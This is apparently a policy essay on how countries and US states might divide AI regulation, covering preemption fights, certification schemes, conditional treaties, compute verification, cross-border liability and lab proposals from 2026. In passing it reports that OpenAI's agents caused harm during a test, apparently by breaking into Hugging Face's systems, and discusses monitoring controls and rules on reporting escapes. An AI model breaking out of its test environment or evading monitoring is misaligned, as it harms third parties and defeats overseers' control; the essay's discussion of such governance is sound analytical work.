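The example of two equal blocs shows the possible gain from combining common minimums with national variety. When harm stayed within each bloc, a split fell 5 units short of the best result, while a uniform policy could fall 10 short. When harm was global with a shared cause, a split could fall 15 short and a uniform policy 10. Suppose the blocs face one decision of each kind, and the cautious view could be right about one and wrong about the other. The worst case is 20 short if they differ on both decisions or adopt a uniform policy on both, but 15 if they differ on the local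 decision and act together on the global one. They lose that advantage if they sort the decisions wrongly or if one of them breaks the joint rule.

### Floors and ceilings

A common minimum lets countries adopt stricter AI rules but not laxer ones. If the minimum is too weak, a country worried about AI can add to it, but if it is too strict, a country that wants looser rules is still bound by it. A ceiling prevents countries from adopting stricter rules, so if it is set too low, a worried country can't add the protections it wants. Someone unsure how dangerous AI is might therefore prefer a modest minimum and no ceiling.

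Strengthening a weak common minimum with stricter national rules helps less when harm crosses borders. A state with stricter rules on frontier training restrains its own developers, but its people remain exposed to harm from developers elsewhere. The common minimum for such training therefore has to be roughly right from the start or easy to raise.

American politicians have spent the past year arguing over whether federal law should override state AI laws, which lawyers call preemption. Congress has seldom preempted state laws without setting a federal rule in their place, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), but the moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have done so. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State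 AI* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no power to override state laws in this way.

In May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's law on AI discrimination, based mainly on notices. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The original law, one of the more promising experiments in American AI policy, never took effect.

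In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the ban would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because the ban was so broad. Bullock would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replace only state rules on those subjects.

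The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, came closer to that trade. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in just those three areas. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for children and control over their own purchasing. Within the three areas, the bill set a maximum as well as a minimum. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that removed the maximum, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

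It may be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose a state makes developers publish their safety plans in full, while federal law lets them leave out details that would help an attacker. Each government could claim to protect people better. State rules can also conflict. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, complained about laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they may collect to do it. A common minimum wouldn't remove such conflicts. CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

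Weinberg, in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, replies that compliance costs are trivial for the few companies that frontier laws cover. He wants Congress to set a floor for dangers such as cross-border harm and let states go further. He argues that several legislatures working in parallel will cover more ground than one, and that Congress has a poor record on technology. Utah's Doug Fiefia objected to even a temporary ceiling because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

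A compromise between a floor and a ceiling is also possible. Fu and Phillips-Robins recall that in 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California seek permission to keep its own. Carmakers could cope with two standards, but not more. Congress left states less room on genetically modified food, where a much weaker federal standard replaced Vermont's labelling law less than a month after it took effect.

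Two standards would be harder to maintain for frontier models because developers can't easily train a separate model for each state. If California set stricter training rules than the federal minimum, developers might in practice follow them everywhere. States would then keep their legal right to differ, but developers would sell only one kind of model.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill setting minimum AI standards may still fail. It would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that overriding a veto would be very hard. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may act first.

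### Certifying countries

No legislature can impose minimum standards on sovereign countries, so countries would have to enforce them on one another. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this. An international organisation would set minimum standards of oversight and check whether each country's regulators met them. It would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop selling specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal borrows from the international bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering.

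This suits the middle course because national regulators would do the daily work, and each country could be as strict as it liked above the standard. Countries would also have a selfish reason to join. If meeting the standard costs a country 3 units and losing trade with the members would cost it 8, it will comply even if it thinks the danger is exaggerated.

The threat works only if members are willing to carry it out, though, and a trade ban hurts them too. Excluding a small country might cost the members 1 unit in total and avert a danger they value at 4 units. Excluding the United States or China might cost them 20, and either government could guess that the members wouldn't do it. Those two countries also have most of the world's AI computing power, so the threat is least believable against the countries whose compliance matters most.

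Customs officers also can't tell by looking at a car or a medicine whether its designers used an uncertified model. Companies would have to keep records of the AI used at each stage, and could falsify them. Anyone could use a downloadable model from an uncertified country without leaving a trace in the final product. A scheme for civilian AI would not cover military laboratories.

Certification can also become a formality, and Bullock gives two American examples. xAI complied with California's law by publishing a bare-bones safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to make the company improve it. Illinois will require audits but lets developers hire and pay their auditors, so auditors will tend to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. An international certifier could have the same problems with countries, particularly if it depended on them for money. Bullock proposes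 a federal agency that would license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and be able to revoke licences. An international body would need similar powers over national regulators.

A few countries could start such a club without the rest. They would gain access to one another's markets and chips and learn whether the inspections worked. But the club couldn't prevent a dangerous training run in a powerful country that didn't join.

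### Commitments that wait for others

A country that doesn't want to go first can promise to follow a rule once enough others have made the same promise. Nobody gives anything up until the agreement takes effect, unlike in the conditional pause that Geoffrey Irving defends, in which one company stops and waits to see who follows.

Suppose five countries develop frontier AI. A country loses 3 units by keeping a safety rule, and each country that keeps it makes each of the five safer by 1 unit. A country that keeps the rule alone ends up 2 units worse off. If all five keep it, each gains 2. If only four keep it, each of the four gains 1, and the fifth gains 4 because it avoids the 3-unit loss.

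A treaty could take effect once four countries have joined. None of the four would then want to leave, because the agreement would collapse and the country that left would lose its gain of 1. But every country would prefer to be the one outside, so they might all wait. Requiring all five to join removes this temptation, because staying out yields nothing and joining yields 2. But it also gives each country a veto, so a single mistaken refusal would keep the treaty from starting.

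In this example each member's precautions add to total safety, so four members are much better than none. If a single careless developer could cause a global catastrophe and the danger had a shared cause, four members might achieve almost nothing. The treaty would then have to list the countries able to build the dangerous system and take effect only once all of them had joined. It would also have to provide for countries that can't build such a system today but may be able to in five years.

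Members also need to know whether the others are keeping their promises. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety. They said the pause hurt OpenAI competitively, and that labs increasingly make such decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards.

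### Checking large training runs

Several of the researchers who proposed certification, led by Ben Harack, addressed this problem in a 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. The report notes that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply, and it examines several possible agreements and ways of checking compliance.

Training a frontier model is easier to check than most AI work because it takes so many chips. Inspectors could first use manufacturers' sales records to estimate where the chips went. Each country would declare its large data centres, and inspectors would compare the declarations with the sales records, electricity use and satellite images. At a declared site, they would check whether the operator's reported work accounted for the chips' running time. Employees could report hidden work through a protected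 channel.

This approach relies on large training runs being hard to hide. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days, which is hard to hide. If better methods later produced the same capability with a tenth of the computation, about 2,900 chips would be enough. The bill would let an official raise the threshold, but its summary doesn't mention a power to lower it. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and pause all training above it until a federal review process was in place, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. With any threshold, much of a system's ability may come from many smaller steps after the main training run, which are harder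 to detect.

Combining methods makes a secret training run easier to detect. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of spotting one, at least one check would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if each check also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a country that was complying, there would be a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Governments would need a procedure for resolving doubts before any of them restarted its own programme in response.

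The checks don't have to be perfect. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, suppose two evenly matched countries each consider catastrophe as bad as winning is good. Racing alone is worth about 0.57 to each and a mutual pause 0.5, so each would cheat if nobody could see. If the rival noticed in time and raced too, cheating would be worth only about 0.28. Each country therefore does better by keeping the pause if its chance of being caught in time is above roughly one in four. The threat of being caught deters cheating only if the rival is willing to resume racing. A country that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good would keep pausing even after the other cheated, so it would need a different penalty, such as cutting off the cheater's supply of chips.

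Measuring the size of a training run doesn't show inspectors whether the model is safe. To judge that, they need access to the model and the people who built it, and companies guard both. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. Rival governments would be even more wary of granting access, since an inspector might be a spy.

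Verifying a limit on all frontier training requires the consent of every country that hosts such training. A few allies could inspect one another's data centres and share what they knew about chip sales elsewhere, but they couldn't enter a Chinese data centre without China's agreement.

### Paying for harm abroad

Cross-border liability would make a developer compensate foreign victims. Suppose a company would gain 5 units by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units of damage, 100 at home and 900 abroad. If only victims at home can claim, the company expects to pay 1 and releases the model. If everyone can claim, it expects to pay 10 and holds the model back. Or it could spend 2 on safeguards that cut the chance of an accident to 0.2%, which would lower its expected damages to 2 and leave an expected profit of 1 from releasing the safer model.

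Liability has an advantage over a detailed rule because countries don't have to agree in advance on the right safeguards. They could keep different safety laws and agree only that their courts would hear claims from foreign victims and enforce one another's judgments. That would work among a few countries if the developer had property in one of them.

To win damages, a victim has to identify the model and, under most rules, show that its developer was careless. Hugging Face learned who was behind the July break-in because OpenAI traced its own agents. If someone misused a downloadable model, they might have no money, and a court would have to decide how much blame the model's publisher deserved. A company also can't pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example had only 200 units, it would expect to lose 2 without the safeguards and 2.4 with them, including their cost, so it would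 release the model without them. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but not with a disaster that was too large for any insurer or that destroyed the courts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to keep existing liability alongside new regulation. He thinks a company that has followed the regulations should still pay for harm caused by its carelessness, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) argues that liability and verification both need someone with the power to enforce them, and that there is no world government to do so. Kapelko suggests a voluntary body that would arrange cooperation between labs, charge them a fee, spend it on safety research and exclude any lab that cheated. By Kapelko's own analysis, this fails if the research also makes AI more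 capable, which safety research sometimes does.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

Until this year, most proposals for joint limits came from outside the companies. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. By one count, the signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

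In September, Amodei went further and called for slower development. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed. Trump dismissed their calls and said the idea that AI would destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The White House accord that followed on 29 September sets no limit on speed or capability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that six companies promised. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour and make sure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, an outside auditor or evaluator would check again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports. The signatories would meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord names no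 common auditor or testing method. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Amodei published a legislative plan on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

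- Companies would assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before general release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an authorised third party would test the models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access close to that of employees.
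- Companies would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's capability, and the authorities could stop training or deployment that fell short.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to examine each model before it helps build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, during which it may use a model for safety research if the model has passed internal checks. The company also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and said it would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready. Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards. He rejects a pause as "both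 infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Altman and Brockman published their proposal the same day. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed people, which would rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each capability threshold, a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor the models. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested similar common limits eight days earlier. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist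 Jakub Pachocki* reports that he did not specify the first limit or when it might begin. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman also left open who would verify compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the limit. Pachocki has accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

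The two plans differ most over who decides. Amodei would let public authorities make the final decisions, while OpenAI's proposal depends on the labs agreeing among themselves. OpenAI's version could start sooner and might include foreign companies without a treaty. But a lab that fell behind could quit, and it's hard to see what would stop it.

### Which parts need everybody

Risk assessments, audits, incident reports and evaluators inside companies make a country's developers safer whatever other countries do, and they cost a small part of a frontier company's budget. The benefit is smaller if dangers have a shared cause, but what evaluators learn about one company's models may help everyone who uses similar methods.

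A waiting period falls in between. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead of Chinese ones and lose the full length of each wait. Their lead would cover two waits of 90 days or three of 60, and the next one would put them behind. The real loss would probably be smaller, because they could keep working with older models and Chinese companies learn partly from American releases. The United States could therefore begin alone, but to keep the rule for years it would need a larger lead or a similar rule in China.

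Amodei wants to slow China by tightening chip controls. Wiblin thinks this would also strengthen the American position in treaty negotiations. It might, but Chinese leaders could also conclude that pacing is a plan to keep them behind and refuse to discuss it.

A limit on capability works only if every country that could exceed it takes part. If only American labs respected the limit, it would hold until a Chinese company reached it, and the American labs would then have to choose between breaking the limit and giving up the lead. The tools that the July signatories asked for don't require every country to take part. A few countries could pay for better inspection methods now, though the methods would be most useful after the United States and China had agreed to accept inspectors.

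The White House accord covers only six companies in one country. It could still be a good starting point for a common minimum if its signatories agreed on a testing method and published the results, because other governments could then adopt the same tests without giving up their own rules.

### The case against enforcing one rule everywhere

A system strong enough to enforce a worldwide limit could become dangerous. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett warned that enforcement could bring tyranny, or that the pause might never end.

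The fear of tyranny becomes more plausible as training requires fewer chips. At first, inspectors would need to watch a few dozen buildings. If the same capability later needed a tenth of the chips, and then a hundredth, they would have to watch universities, ordinary companies and eventually people's homes. Each extension would seem reasonable to somebody who believed that one secret training run could kill everyone. A government or international body that knew so much about what people do on their computers could use that knowledge for other purposes, and citizens would have nowhere to move beyond its power.

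A pause could last forever without anyone planning it. People would blame officials for a disaster that followed its end, but few would blame them for medicines that were never invented because it continued. Countries that were ahead when the pause began might also want to extend it to keep their lead.

Uniform rules can also spread one mistake to every country, and they remove the comparison that would reveal it. If every country bans a useful technique for making AI safer because it looks dangerous, no country is left to show that it works. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame America's nuclear and drug regulators for slowing innovation more than safety requires, and that a single AI regulator could become a similar bottleneck. Patients can see which drugs other countries have approved, but they couldn't make that comparison if one regulator decided for the whole world.

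Defenders of common minimums can reply that most of these arguments are against a total halt. Requiring a few large developers to report incidents doesn't require surveillance of homes. Even a limit on training could be narrow. Governments could agree to let it lapse once enforcing it would require watching ordinary computers, and then rely on better defences. The limit would then only provide more time, which someone who expects any superintelligence to cause a catastrophe would find inadequate.

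Rules can also expire by default. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could appeal to a court. An international pause could work similarly, but one mistaken government could end it too soon if continuing it required unanimous consent, or prolong it needlessly if ending it did. A majority vote would make both mistakes much less likely, but great powers have rarely agreed to be bound by one.

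Coercion is also possible without a common rule. If one country's system can harm everybody, its government imposes a risk on people who never voted for it, and a frightened rival might attack its data centres. Belrose and Barnett's warning is a good reason to prefer common rules that are narrow, enforced nationally and expire automatically, but it is a weaker reason to have no common rules, unless one thinks the danger from AI is small.

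### Sorting six decisions

How much countries should agree on depends on the decision. The table answers the same questions for six decisions, with "disputed" marking answers on which informed people disagree.

| Decision | How far the effects travel | Can a country reverse it? | What variation would teach | Is a common minimum needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in schools | Mostly to its own pupils | Yes, within a year or two | A lot, through test scores and pupils' wellbeing | No |
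| AI in hiring | Mostly to local applicants, but rules on developers can spread | The rule, yes; a lost job offer, often not | A lot, if researchers agree on how to measure fairness | No (disputed) |
| Data-centre siting | Noise and power bills stay local; emissions and computing power don't | A refusal, easily; a finished building, slowly | Effects on power prices, jobs and water | No (disputed where the aim is to slow AI) |
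| Release of downloadable models | Worldwide | No | Little, because copies reach every country | Yes, above some level of capability (disputed) |
| Frontier training runs | Possibly worldwide (disputed) | Only while the developer controls every copy | Which safeguards find faults, but little about rare disasters | Yes (disputed) |
| Automated AI research | Worldwide, through faster progress and racing (size disputed) | Hardly, once rivals have the results | Whether waiting periods reveal problems, if companies publish | Yes, at least among the leaders (disputed) |

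In hiring, the dispute is mostly about cost. Technology companies want one standard, and a small company selling recruitment software in 50 states can fairly complain about the cost of complying with different rules. Shared definitions and test methods would address much of that complaint while letting each state decide how much unfairness to tolerate. They would also make results easier to compare across states.

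Voters have already begun to decide where data centres go. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Americans passed more than 40 measures restricting them in November, while Landes cites a count of about 33 out of 45. Landes writes that voters were concerned mainly about power bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, not AI research. Those are sound reasons to decide locally. But a town that blocks a data centre to slow AI will probably move it to another town, so a country that wants to limit computing power needs a national rule, and perhaps an international one.

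Downloadable models are the hardest case for common minimums, because the effects of a release cross borders and no country can undo them. A minimum that left out one capable country would fail as soon as a developer there published a dangerous model. Kapoor and Narayanan would object that controls on release are bound to leak, and that defenders need open models too, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the July attack. Their argument is strong for models that mainly help people find software flaws, since the software's owners can look for the same flaws. It is weaker for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because producing better vaccines takes longer than copying a file. A narrow common rule could require developers to test for that ability before releasing a model's weights, and let each country decide how to handle other releases.

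The disagreement over frontier training is about whether a system could cause harm before anyone chose to release it. OpenAI's agents did so during a test, so at least a rule on isolating systems and reporting escapes seems justified, even to people who doubt the larger danger. Whether governments should also limit the size of training runs depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

So few companies currently do automated AI research that a common minimum would be unusually easy to begin. Pachocki has warned that as soon as 2027, AI could speed up its own development faster than people learn to monitor it. If he is right, governments would have little time to compare different policies, and the country that moved fastest would set the pace for the rest. A 60-day wait would delay progress slightly if he is wrong. But a rule that covered only American companies would not restrict Chinese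 companies using the same methods, and neither government has yet offered the other a waiting period of its own.
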